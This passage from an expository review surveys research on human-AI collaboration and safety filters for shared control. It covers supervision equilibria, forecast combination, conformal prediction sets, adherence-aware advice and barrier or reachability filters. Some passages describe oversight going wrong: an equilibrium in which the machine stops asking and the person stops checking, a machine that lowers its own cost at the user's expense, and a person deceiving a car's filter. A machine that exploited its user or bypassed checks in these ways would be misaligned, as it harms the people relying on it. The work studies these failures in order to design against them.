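Their second theorem shows that if any safe pair of policies exists, then one of the safe pairs has the lowest supervision cost, and neither side can reduce that cost alone without making the pair unsafe. But the table also contains a bad equilibrium, in which the machine always acts and the person always trusts. Neither gains by changing alone, because asking or checking would only add a cost. So proving that learning reaches an equilibrium doesn't prove that it reaches the safe one. In this example the bad equilibrium is fragile, because asking becomes the better choice once the person checks more than 0.2% of the time. It would be more stable if checking had a higher cost or the danger were less severe.

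The guarantee weakens if the person and the machine only approximately share a reward. If each one's reward can differ from the common reward by up to κ per step, the person can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ) when the machine stops asking, where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 40 points, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action.

In the experiment, a program crossed a grid in which lava had appeared on its usual route. Unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero as the two sides learned, and by the end they intervened on 28.2% of steps. A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock. After training, the machine asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the overseer's checks followed almost the same pattern. However, the overseer was another language model trained on the same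 reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would learn to check at the right moments.

### How people adapt to adapting machines

Few studies have measured adaptation on both sides. The review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found only seven works on genuinely mutual adaptation, and almost nothing that measured whether the joint result improved over time.

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports three controlled experiments with 20 people in each. Participants moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their own action and on the machine's, which they couldn't see. The machine had a different objective, but not one directly opposed to theirs.

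In the first experiment, the machine kept adjusting its action to reduce its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At the slowest speed, play settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own action. At the fastest speed, play settled near the point a person would choose if they knew the machine would always make its best response, which favoured the person. The machine's goal was the same at every speed, so a designer can change who benefits by changing only the learning speed.

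In the second experiment, the machine estimated how people responded to it and chose its best policy given that estimate. People adapted in turn, and the outcome again became better for them and worse for the machine.

The third experiment had the opposite result. The machine's action followed a rule that depended on the person's action. The machine tried two slightly different versions of the rule, compared its own cost under each, and moved towards the version with the lower cost, without having to work out what people wanted. After several repetitions, the machine's cost was statistically indistinguishable from the lowest possible, while the person's had risen.

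In all the experiments, people's choices stayed close to the best response to the machine's current policy. This supports the assumption of consistency, at least for a task with one movement and immediate feedback. It also shows that consistency does little to protect the person. The imitate-then-commit robot relies on a person's good responses to preserve that person's reward, but the machine in the third experiment used the same kind of responses to lower its own cost, leaving the person worse off.

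## People who decide with a machine's advice

Suppose a program diagnoses 90 of 100 skin photographs correctly, and a doctor working alone diagnoses 80. Both are right on 75 photographs, only the program on 15, only the doctor on 5, and neither on the last 5. If the doctor sees the program's answers and follows them only when they are right, 95 of the final diagnoses are correct. A doctor who always follows the program gets 90 right, one who ignores it gets 80, and one who follows it only when it is wrong gets 75. A doctor who misreads the output could do even worse. The program is equally accurate with each of these doctors, so its accuracy alone can't guarantee the accuracy of the final diagnoses.

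### Two good forecasts that combine badly

One apparent solution is for each side to say how sure it is, so that the surer one can decide. This can fail even when both sides judge their own certainty perfectly. A forecaster is calibrated if 80% of the cases that they rate at 80% turn out positive, and likewise for every other figure. In this example, both the doctor and the program are calibrated:

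| Doctor's estimate of illness | Program's estimate of illness | Patients | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 40 | 20 |

The doctor estimates an 80% chance of illness for 50 patients, of whom 40 are ill, and a 40% chance for the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. The same is true of the program. Either one alone would diagnose 40 + 30 = 70 patients correctly. When they disagree, the pair follows the 80% estimate because it is further from 50%, and so diagnoses illness. All 20 of those diagnoses are wrong, and the pair diagnoses only 60 patients correctly. Averaging the two estimates gives 60% in those cases, which leads to the same mistakes.

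In a second hospital, all 20 of the disputed patients are ill, along with 30 of the 40 with two high estimates and 10 of the 40 with two low ones. Each forecaster is still calibrated and still gets 70 right alone, but following whichever is more confident now gets 80 right. The estimates are the same in both hospitals, so no one can tell from them which rule to use.

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) studies fixed rules that turn the probabilities given by two or more calibrated forecasters into a yes-or-no answer. The paper calls a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate forecaster, whatever the cases are like. It proves that every reliable rule follows a single forecaster in all cases, except possibly when that forecaster gives a probability of 50% or when any forecaster is completely certain.

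A calibrated forecaster who says 0% or 100% is always right, so the other forecaster can safely defer. An estimate of 99% isn't enough, because the remaining 1% may be the cases in which the other forecaster disagrees. Since deferring is safe when a forecaster is certain, one possible division of labour is for one forecaster to make the decisions and the other only to correct obvious errors.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that combining forecasts usually fails. Combining works if the errors are independent, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, or if someone has kept a record of what happened when the forecasters disagreed. With such a record, the first hospital would learn to treat disputed patients as healthy and would also get 80 right. If forecasts are judged by squared error instead of by correct yes-or-no answers, averaging is never worse than the worse forecaster.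 In the first hospital, it reduces the squared error from 0.200 to 0.192, although it produces more wrong diagnoses.

### When a second opinion adds information

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, give a method for finding cases where an expert's opinion is useful. It sorts cases into groups within which no available model can distinguish positive cases from negative ones, then checks whether the expert can. If so, a simple formula based on the expert's answer predicts better than all of those models within the group. It reduces the squared error by at least four times the square of the covariance between the expert's answer and the truth. For example, if half of a group is ill and the expert is right about 70% of both the ill and the healthy, the covariance is 0.1 and the error falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

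They applied the method to 500 chest X-rays, which eight leading models and three radiologists had checked for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the models. But all eight models diagnosed a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6%), and the published error rates imply that 42 of these patients didn't have one. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106 real cases.

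Replacing the models' answers with this radiologist's would therefore gain only one correct diagnosis. The radiologist's answer is more useful as a second opinion, which could help a hospital decide whom to examine again. Within this group, the chance of a collapse is 72% before the radiologist answers, 79% if the radiologist sees a collapse and 49% if not. However, the study treated the majority vote of five other radiologists as the truth, which may have favoured people who shared their colleagues' habits.

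### From one answer to a list

A program can also return a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers, and leave the final choice to the person. Conformal prediction builds such lists with a guaranteed coverage rate, the share of cases in which the list contains the true answer. Paat and Shen (2025) describe the standard procedure in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*. It starts with past cases whose true answers are known, say 99 skin photographs. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the true diagnosis, so a high score means the program was badly wrong.

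The program then sorts the scores and chooses a cut-off. For a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th smallest. For a new photograph, the program calculates a score for every possible diagnosis and lists each diagnosis whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the list contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the program rates a photograph as 55% mole, 30% melanoma, 10% wart and 5% something else, the list contains mole and melanoma.

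The guarantee holds because, if the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its true diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list. The program's probabilities don't have to be accurate, because a bad program produces longer lists. But the guarantee fails if the new patients differ from the old ones. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With only 99 past cases, the chance that a particular cut-off puts the true diagnosis on the list typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

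The coverage rate holds whatever the doctor does, because the program fixes the list before the doctor sees it. The accuracy of the doctor's choice isn't guaranteed. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that a prediction set doesn't indicate which options in it are more likely. A doctor could use the set to check a first guess, to rule out other options, or to justify picking at random.

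### Choosing from the list or beyond it

Some systems force the person to choose from the list. Accuracy is then the coverage rate, which is how often the list contains the right answer, times how often the person picks that answer when it is there. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time without help and is given lists with 90% coverage. If the doctor picks the true diagnosis from 95% of the lists that contain it, accuracy rises to 85.5%. If the doctor picks it from only 85% of them, accuracy falls to 76.5%.

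A system that makes people choose from a list of options doesn't rely on them to judge when to trust the machine, but it can cause counterfactual harm, where a person gets a case wrong with the machine's help that they would have got right alone. For example, a doctor who recognizes a rare tumour can't diagnose it if it isn't on the list. If removing wrong options never makes a person abandon the right one, harm occurs only when the list omits the right answer, so lists that include it in 90% of cases cause harm in at most 10%.

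In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) developed a method that keeps the rate of harm below a level the user chooses, given assumptions about how people choose from lists. Using data from two studies with people, they found that reducing harm also reduces accuracy. Suppose, for example, that longer lists contain the right answer 98% of the time, but the doctor picks it from only 85% of the lists that contain it because there are more wrong options. Harm falls to at most 2%, but accuracy falls from 85.5% to 83.3%.

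Other systems only suggest the list. People can then answer correctly when the list omits the right answer, but they can also choose an answer outside a list that contains it. Coverage therefore no longer limits accuracy in either direction, and the evidence for this approach comes from experiments. In a preregistered trial, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal lists than with fixed-length lists in all three tasks. A conformal list gets longer when the program's prediction is less certain, which gives people information that a fixed length can't.

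Ordinary coverage isn't enough when the decision changes the outcome, as when a doctor chooses a treatment. Suppose a program lists the likely results of two treatments, and each list includes the true result for 90% of patients but is too optimistic for a different 10%. A doctor who picks the treatment with the better list will tend to pick the one that is too optimistic, so the list for the chosen treatment may be wrong for 20% of patients. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) therefore require coverage for the chosen treatment. They construct lists that meet this requirement if the decision-maker always takes the option whose worst listed result is best, but the guarantee doesn't apply to a doctor who chooses in some other way.

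### Keeping right answers and adding missing ones

In Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, the person goes first. The doctor writes down a list H of plausible diagnoses, and the machine turns it into a final list C by removing some and adding others. If Y is the true diagnosis, the final list must satisfy two conditions:

P(Y is not in C, given that it was in H) ≤ ε

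P(Y is in C, given that it was not in H) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits counterfactual harm, meaning here that the machine removes a right answer, whether or not the doctor then chooses wrongly. The second requires complementarity, meaning that the machine supplies right answers the doctor missed. In other research, complementarity means that the human and machine together outperform either one alone, which is a stronger claim.

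Noorani and colleagues prove that the shortest lists that meet both conditions use two cut-offs, one for diagnoses the doctor proposed and one for the rest. Conformal prediction sets both cut-offs from the scores of the correct diagnoses in past cases. Suppose the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis in 99 past cases and missed it in 19. If we want to keep 95% of the correct diagnoses the doctor proposed, we set the first cut-off at the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. If we want to recover 70% of those the doctor missed, we set the second at the 14th smallest of the 19.

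They tested these targets on blurred photographs of objects. Lists of people's two most frequent answers contained the correct answer 80% of the time. The combined lists averaged 1.49 entries and contained it 90% of the time, as the targets imply (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.90). The machine's own lists averaged 1.65 entries for similar coverage.

In a medical test, a rule-based program's top diagnosis stood in for a doctor's and was right 71% of the time. Combining the program with GPT-5 produced lists that included the correct diagnosis 91% of the time and averaged 1.59 diagnoses. With the weaker GPT-4o, the lists included it 90% of the time but averaged 2.84 diagnoses. A weak model can meet the same guarantee, but with longer and therefore less useful lists.

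These cut-offs are valid only if the doctor keeps writing lists the same way. A doctor who notices that the machine adds missing diagnoses may stop thinking of them, and then the past cases no longer represent the new ones. Noorani and colleagues therefore also give a version that adjusts the cut-offs after every case.

### A conversation with no model of the person

*Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) extends this adjustment to whole conversations. In each round, the person gives a list and a message, and the machine replies with its own list and message. The person decides when to stop, and then both receive the true answer. The user specifies what counts as harm. In the experiments, harm occurred if, in at least one round, the person's list contained the true answer and the machine's list did not. A complementarity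 error occurred if neither list contained the true answer in the final round.

The machine gives every candidate answer a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for likely answers. It keeps those of the person's candidates that score at or below a cut-off τ. The cut-off starts at zero and changes after each conversation:

new τ = max(0, τ + η(E − ε)).

Here E is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if not, ε is the target rate, and η is the step size. With η = 0.05 and ε = 5%, a conversation with harm raises the cut-off by 0.0475 and one without harm lowers it by 0.0025. A second cut-off, for answers that the person left out, changes in the same way. After T conversations, the share with harm is at most

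ε + (1 + η)/(ηT).

Once the cut-off τ reaches 1, the machine keeps everything on the person's list, so harm is impossible and τ can't rise any further. The cut-off therefore never exceeds 1 + η, and since harm raises it, the number of harmful conversations can't exceed the target by much. With η = 0.05, the excess is at most 21 conversations, which allows a harm rate of 26% after 100 conversations but only 7.1% after 1,000. The proof doesn't depend on the person's behaviour, so the bound holds even if the person is careless, learns, loses trust or deliberately tries to break it.

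However, the guarantee covers only the machine's lists. It doesn't limit their length, and the person may still choose wrongly. It also requires someone to reveal the true answer after every conversation, which a hospital often can't do. Unlike the conditions in the 2025 paper, it limits errors as a share of all conversations, so if the person's final list misses the truth 20% of the time, a machine that never helps still satisfies a complementarity target of 50%.

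In a medical simulation, GPT-4o-mini played a doctor who knew the patient's age, sex and first symptoms and always listed two diagnoses. A DeepSeek model saw other clinical evidence, and the two talked for up to six rounds. The error rates settled close to their targets. When the harm target was looser, the simulated doctor gave up correct diagnoses more often, and when the complementarity target was stricter, it recovered more of the ones it had missed. But it was instructed to reconsider in every round and not to repeat its answer stubbornly, so these results are weak evidence of how real doctors would respond.

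In the second experiment, 50 people each completed 20 trials. They saw a cluttered picture for one second, estimated the number of shapes of one kind and gave a range of three whole numbers. The machine, which was given a noisy copy of the picture, then produced a list. The participants saw the picture again for half a second and revised their range. The machine produced a second list, and the participants gave a final range.

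In the version with the strictest limits, people whose first range was right abandoned the true number in 5.1% of trials when the machine's list included it, and in 35.3% when it didn't. In another version, people whose range was wrong found the true number in 35.8% of trials when the list included it, and in 6.4% when it didn't. These comparisons may exaggerate the lists' influence, because the machine probably made more errors on hard pictures, where people were also less sure.

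Comparing the versions is a fairer test because the study assigned participants to them without regard to skill. Raising the harm target from 5% to 30% made people abandon right answers more often, and loosening the complementarity target from 50% to 70% made them recover fewer right answers. The guarantee seems to influence decisions in the intended direction, but there were only about 17 people per version. Even when the machine listed the missing number, people usually did not adopt it.

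### What people do with advice

The largest body of evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports, people with AI did better on average than people alone, but significantly worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses were in tasks that required a decision, while the gains were in creating content.

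Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents keep up to date, finds the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies of generative AI. People gained more when the AI was better than they were, but on average the person and the AI together still did worse than the better of the two alone. Results were better when the person and the AI divided the work.

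Feedback may help people learn when to trust advice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data. In studies that explained the AI's advice and also told people whether their decisions had been right, people and the AI together tended to do better than either alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, they tended to do worse together than the better of the two alone. Other differences between the studies may explain this result.

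In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice suspended judgement less often than people without it, even when the advice was wrong. They were still less willing to suspend judgement when they were paid for accuracy. A safeguard that relies on users to stop and ask when they are unsure may therefore be weakest when a machine has just given them an answer.

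People don't always take advice, even when they can see that it is better than their own choice. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) asked 1,408 people to fill a virtual knapsack with the most valuable combination of items they could choose from a set of 18 without exceeding a weight limit. Some received suggestions from one of six models of differing quality. The screen showed those participants the value of both their own selection and the model's, so they could have submitted the better one.

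People solving knapsack problems without advice averaged 90.9% of the best possible value. With the worst model, whose suggestions were worth 72%, they averaged 89.4%. With the best model, whose suggestions were worth 92%, they averaged 92.6%. They corrected most of the bad advice but gained little from the good advice. Sometimes they submitted selections worth less than the model's suggestion, and the average loss from this grew as the models improved. A program could have prevented these losses by submitting whichever was worth more, the person's selection or the model's suggestion, because the value of a knapsack is easy to check, which isn't true of a diagnosis.

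Bonuses of up to 20 pence for each percentage point had no measurable effect, but Sühr and colleagues varied the bonus only for people without advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether money would make people give advice more attention.

Bad decisions can also end up in the next model if a company trains it on what its advised users decided. Each model is better than the last until people can no longer improve on the advice, but if people make the advice worse, each model is worse than the last. In the knapsack task, this process would settle at about 92% of the best value, assuming that each new model copied its users perfectly. The company couldn't tell whether the end point was good by comparing the model with its users, because they would agree either way.

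### Advice for people who don't always follow it

A navigation program can recommend any of three routes. The motorway is worth 10 points, the main road 8 and a narrow lane 2. Without advice, the driver takes the motorway 10% of the time, the main road 20% and the lane 70%, which earns 4 points on average. The driver dislikes motorways and follows advice to take one only 20% of the time, but follows advice to take the main road 90% of the time.

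In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) assume that a driver who rejects a piece of advice chooses among the other options in the usual proportions. Recommending the motorway then earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3.33 = 4.7 points, while recommending the main road earns 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, so the main road is the better recommendation even though the motorway is the better route.

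Advice can make a person less likely to choose the best action. This happens if the motorway is the best route and a driver takes it 60% of the time without advice but only 40% of the time when advised to. Chen and colleagues therefore let the machine withhold advice. They can also subtract a penalty β from its reward for each piece of advice, so that it gives advice only when following its policy from then on would yield at least β more reward than leaving the person alone to the end.

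If the machine knows everything except how often the person complies, it can start by assuming that they always do. Since a more compliant person can never lower the best achievable reward, this assumption is safely optimistic, and the machine corrects it as the person ignores advice. With high probability, the number of runs in which its policy falls more than ε short of the best is at most of the order

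H²S²A/ε²,

where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. With 10 steps, 20 situations, 3 actions and a tolerance of 1 point out of 10, that is 120,000 runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. A comparable general-purpose method has a bound ten times as large. If the machine knows nothing about the environment or the person in advance, Chen and colleagues' bound grows with H⁵ instead of H².

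Both results assume that the person's habits never change. A driver violates this assumption by losing trust in the program after one traffic jam, or by gradually learning the roads.

A hospital can't tune its risk score to every doctor's habits. If one doctor ignores the score for patients with high blood pressure and another ignores it for patients over 65, they use it on different patients, and the best score for one doctor may differ from the best for the other. Alur and colleagues prove that a single score can be nearly optimal for all doctors if their habits of ignoring it follow simple rules, such as these two. The method groups patients so that, within each group, neither the candidate models nor the doctors' habits help much in predicting who is ill. It then assigns everyone in a group the group's average risk.

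A doctor may follow the score for some patients in a group and ignore it for others. Among the patients for whom the doctor follows it, the score's squared error exceeds that of the best candidate model by at most 6α divided by those patients' share of the group, where α measures how much predictive information remains within the group. If α is 0.001, the excess is at most 0.012 for a doctor who follows the score half the time and at most 0.12 for one who follows it 5% of the time. If doctors could ignore the score in arbitrary ways, only a perfect predictor would be optimal for all of them.

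## Safety filters that hold whatever the operator does

A safety filter can overrule the operator, as automatic emergency braking can overrule a driver, whereas a navigation program can only give advice. The filter passes on a command if the machine can still stay safe afterwards, and otherwise changes it. The guarantee needs no model of the operator, just as a car that obeys the pedals only while it could still stop needs no model of the driver.

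The filter has to look ahead, because an action that does no harm now can make a later failure unavoidable (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024). In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) give the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. The safe set therefore contains only the states from which some backup action can still avoid failure.

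### Which commands pass

A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop, or 35 metres if it first continues at the same speed for half a second. Suppose the filter checks the driver's command every half second, so a command that passes stays in force until the next check. The filter adds the distance the car would cover in that time to the distance it would then need to stop:

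| Driver's command | Clear road needed | 45 m clear | 38 m clear | 32 m clear | 27 m clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 40.75 m | Passes | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Hold speed | 35 m | Passes | Passes | Changed | Changed |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 29.75 m | Passes | Passes | Passes | Changed |
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 25 m | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

With less than 25 metres of clear road, the car is outside the safe set and no command can prevent a collision. Inside the safe set, the simplest filter replaces an unsafe command with full braking. A gentler filter makes the smallest change needed to keep the car there. With 38 metres clear, it would reduce the driver's acceleration from 4 to about 2.1 metres per second squared.

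The filter allows a command only if full braking could still keep the machine safe afterwards, so this backup remains available at every later check, even if the machine never needs it. Hsu and colleagues prove that any filter built this way keeps the machine safe under every possible sequence of commands, provided the backup could keep it safe at the start.

The same proof covers a robot in an unmapped building. The robot treats space as free only if its sensors have confirmed it, and always keeps enough of that space to stop. Exploring can only add to the confirmed free space, as long as the obstacles don't move.

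Remote driving adds a transmission delay, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) therefore puts the filter on board the vehicle and adds a predictor to compensate for the delay.

### Treating everyone else as an opponent

Few machines have a safe set as simple as a stopping distance. Reachability analysis computes it from a model of how the machine moves. Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for failure. V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the machine acts as well as possible and everything outside its control acts as badly as possible:

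V(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }.

Here u is the machine's command, d is whatever the machine doesn't control, and f gives the next state. The computer starts with V = g and applies the formula repeatedly, extending the lookahead by one step each time, until the values stop changing. The safe set contains the states where V is at least zero. The filter passes a command if V will stay at or above zero for every possible d. Otherwise, it replaces the command with the one that has the highest worst-case V.

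V is 38 − 25 = 13 metres for the car with 38 metres of clear road. If the car accelerated at 4 metres per second squared for half a second, it would have 27.5 metres of clear road left and need 30.25 metres to stop. V would then be −2.75 metres, so the filter would change the command.

The formula describes a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent stands for other people, the weather and errors in the model, all within stated limits. It does not include the operator, because the filter can replace the operator's commands. Suppose the car ahead is also travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It could stop in 25 metres, while the filtered car needs 35 with its half-second delay, so the gap must be at least 10 metres. If the filtered car's own brakes might manage only 5 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least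 25 metres.

The size of the calculation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. Six variables with 100 possible values each give a trillion states, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables.

### Limiting how fast the margin shrinks

A filter that waits until the edge of the safe set has to intervene abruptly. A control barrier function, h(x), is a safety margin that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast this margin may shrink:

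dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may fall quickly while it is large, but it can't fall at all once it reaches zero, so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the operator's.

When the filter checks at intervals, the rule can require at least half the margin to remain at the next check. In the example with 38 metres of clear road, the margin is 13 metres, so at least 6.5 metres must remain. Holding speed would leave only 3 metres, so the filter brakes at about 2.6 metres per second squared. A reachability filter would have let the driver hold speed and might have had to brake fully later.

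Finding a valid barrier function is the hard part. No general method exists for complex machines, and a function designed by hand may cover only a small part of the full safe set. If V is smooth enough, it is a valid barrier function, and using it gives both the larger safe set and the gentler intervention.

Researchers have tested barrier filters in real cars with human drivers. The filter in *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025) kept a car in its lane and changed the steering only when necessary. *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety* (Dallas, Talbot and colleagues, 2025) applied a barrier filter to a full-size drifting car, which is unstable without constant correction.

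### When the margin is learned

When a machine has too many variables to calculate V exactly, researchers train a neural network to estimate it. The proof applies to the true V, so an error in the estimate can break the guarantee. If the true value after a command is −1 metre and the network's estimate is +1, the filter allows a command that makes a crash unavoidable.

Hsu and colleagues describe two ways to recover some assurance. The first is a statistical bound on the probability of failure, which holds if the machine works in the range of conditions it trained in. The second uses the network only to propose a backup manoeuvre. The filter then computes every outcome the manoeuvre could have within the stated limits, and passes the operator's command only if all of them are safe. This restores the proof however bad the network is, but it requires a reliable model of the machine and makes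 the filter more cautious.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested a learned filter that had no formal proof on 83 people in a racing simulator. Their barrier filter used the network's estimate of V as the margin and kept its commands as close as possible to the driver's steering, throttle and braking. Twenty-nine people drove with this filter, 29 with one that used the same network but took over only at the last moment, and 25 with no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then five more without help.

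Drivers with the barrier filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The differences in safety between the two filters were not statistically significant either.

The barrier filter intervened more often than the last-moment filter (30.3% vs. 19.7% of the time), but changed the driver's input less on average (0.184 vs. 0.305 on the study's scale). Drivers with the barrier filter also reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-moment filter. Unassisted drivers felt most in control, though not significantly more than those with the barrier filter. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in drivers' sense of control.

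Even a perfect network wouldn't have ruled out collisions in this study, because Oh and colleagues didn't train the filter against hostile opponents. They chose not to because a driver willing to side-swipe another car can always force a crash at close range, and a filter that guarded against this would never let anyone overtake.

Operators may also want different amounts of intervention. *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) adjusts a barrier filter's settings to match a few demonstrations of the force feedback a user prefers. However, if the operator can overpower that force, the filter cannot guarantee safety.

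### Filtering a blend of two commands

In shared autonomy, a robot often averages the operator's command with its own suggestion. The average of two safe commands can be unsafe. If the operator steers left around a post and the robot suggests steering right, the averaged command sends the robot straight into the post.

*A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies a barrier filter after the blending. Ten people in virtual reality used a simulated robot arm to put three cubes in a basket without hitting the surrounding clutter. They tried three controllers, each with and without the robot's suggestions. One controller ignored obstacles, one treated closeness to them as a penalty to weigh against the task, and one used the barrier filter.

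Adding the robot's suggestions increased collisions with the first two controllers. Of the three blended set-ups, the one with the barrier filter had the fewest collisions, but the barrier filter without suggestions had even fewer. Participants' preferences were split between the blended set-up with the barrier filter and plain control with no suggestions or obstacle avoidance. Both scored well for sense of control. None of the differences in overall ratings was statistically significant, and Guler and colleagues do not claim significance for the collision counts.

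The filter didn't prevent every collision, because it approximated the barrier condition, moved the arm in discrete steps and didn't estimate how fast obstacles were moving. In a separate test with moving obstacles and no operator, the arm averaged 2.05 collisions when using the barrier filter and 1.55 when using the cost-based controller, although the collisions were shorter and shallower under the barrier filter. A barrier formula therefore guarantees safety only if the software also meets the theorem's conditions.

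### The cost of caution

A robot that allows for anything nearby people could physically do may find no safe way to make progress, which researchers call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues mention prototype self-driving cars that took the exit ramp because they couldn't find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway. Bajcsy's *Safety & Uncertainty in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a robot that abandons a merge even though the human driver yields.

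One remedy is to assume less extreme behaviour. If the filter assumes that the driver ahead never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, the filtered car needs a gap of 1 metre instead of 10. But if that driver brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the cars collide.

The robot can instead adjust its caution to the person. In one method that Bajcsy describes, it predicts behaviour with the Boltzmann formula and treats β as its confidence in the prediction. While the person behaves as predicted, the filter guards only against reasonably probable actions. When the person deviates from the prediction, the filter again guards against every physically possible action. This is dangerous if someone behaves predictably until the filter stops guarding against unlikely actions and then takes one.

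Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, include this learning in the safety analysis. Their car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8. The car guards against the rider's speeds only when it assigns a probability of at least 20% to the person being a rider.

The state x in the reachability formula now includes the car's beliefs as well as everyone's positions. The calculation therefore accounts for the possibility that a rider moves slowly to look like a pedestrian, and for how quickly the car would detect a change in the rider's movement. The car can also act to find out whether someone is a rider or a pedestrian. In one simulated run, the person switched between moving like a rider and moving like a pedestrian to hide which they were. The car turned left, the person's reaction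 showed that they were a pedestrian, and the car passed safely.

The guarantee holds if the person never does something that only explanations below the 20% threshold would allow. Hu and colleagues ran 1,000 trials of a simplified version in which they could calculate V accurately:

| What the car guards against | Failures if the assumption holds | Average time | Failures if the person breaks it |
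|---|---|---|---|
| Only the most probable explanation | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Explanations that are not currently improbable | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| The same, but allowing for future learning (*Deception Game*) | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |
| Every explanation, always | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |

Including the learning made the car almost as fast as the most optimistic method without any failures, but only while the assumption held. In a larger simulation with a learned approximation of V, the simulated person tried to cause a crash. The *Deception Game* car failed in 5.7% of trials when the person kept within the assumption and in 36.4% when they didn't. When the person broke the assumption, the car that always guarded against everything failed in only 8.1% of trials, but it didn't complete the task in 84%. A less cautious filter therefore relies on a human model again, though of the people around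 the machine instead of its operator.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A safety filter doesn't ensure that the car reaches its destination, because a parked car satisfies the guarantee. A hostile operator can also leave the car blocking a junction, unless the designers have defined that as a failure.

The filter can also act on wrong information. Suppose the driver needs 35 metres of clear road to hold speed. If the sensors report 38 metres when only 28 remain, the filter lets the driver hold speed. Even accurate measurements go out of date, because the robot and its surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*. For a car moving at 20 metres per second, a position measured a tenth of a second ago is wrong by 2 metres.

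A system that can override a person can become dangerous when a sensor fails. In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, faulty sensor data led an automatic system to intervene repeatedly when it shouldn't have. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) cites this case and studies how to limit assistance that may itself be faulty. Some systems decide how much to assist based on the pilot's workload, but faulty assistance also changes that workload, which can loosen the limits on the assistance.

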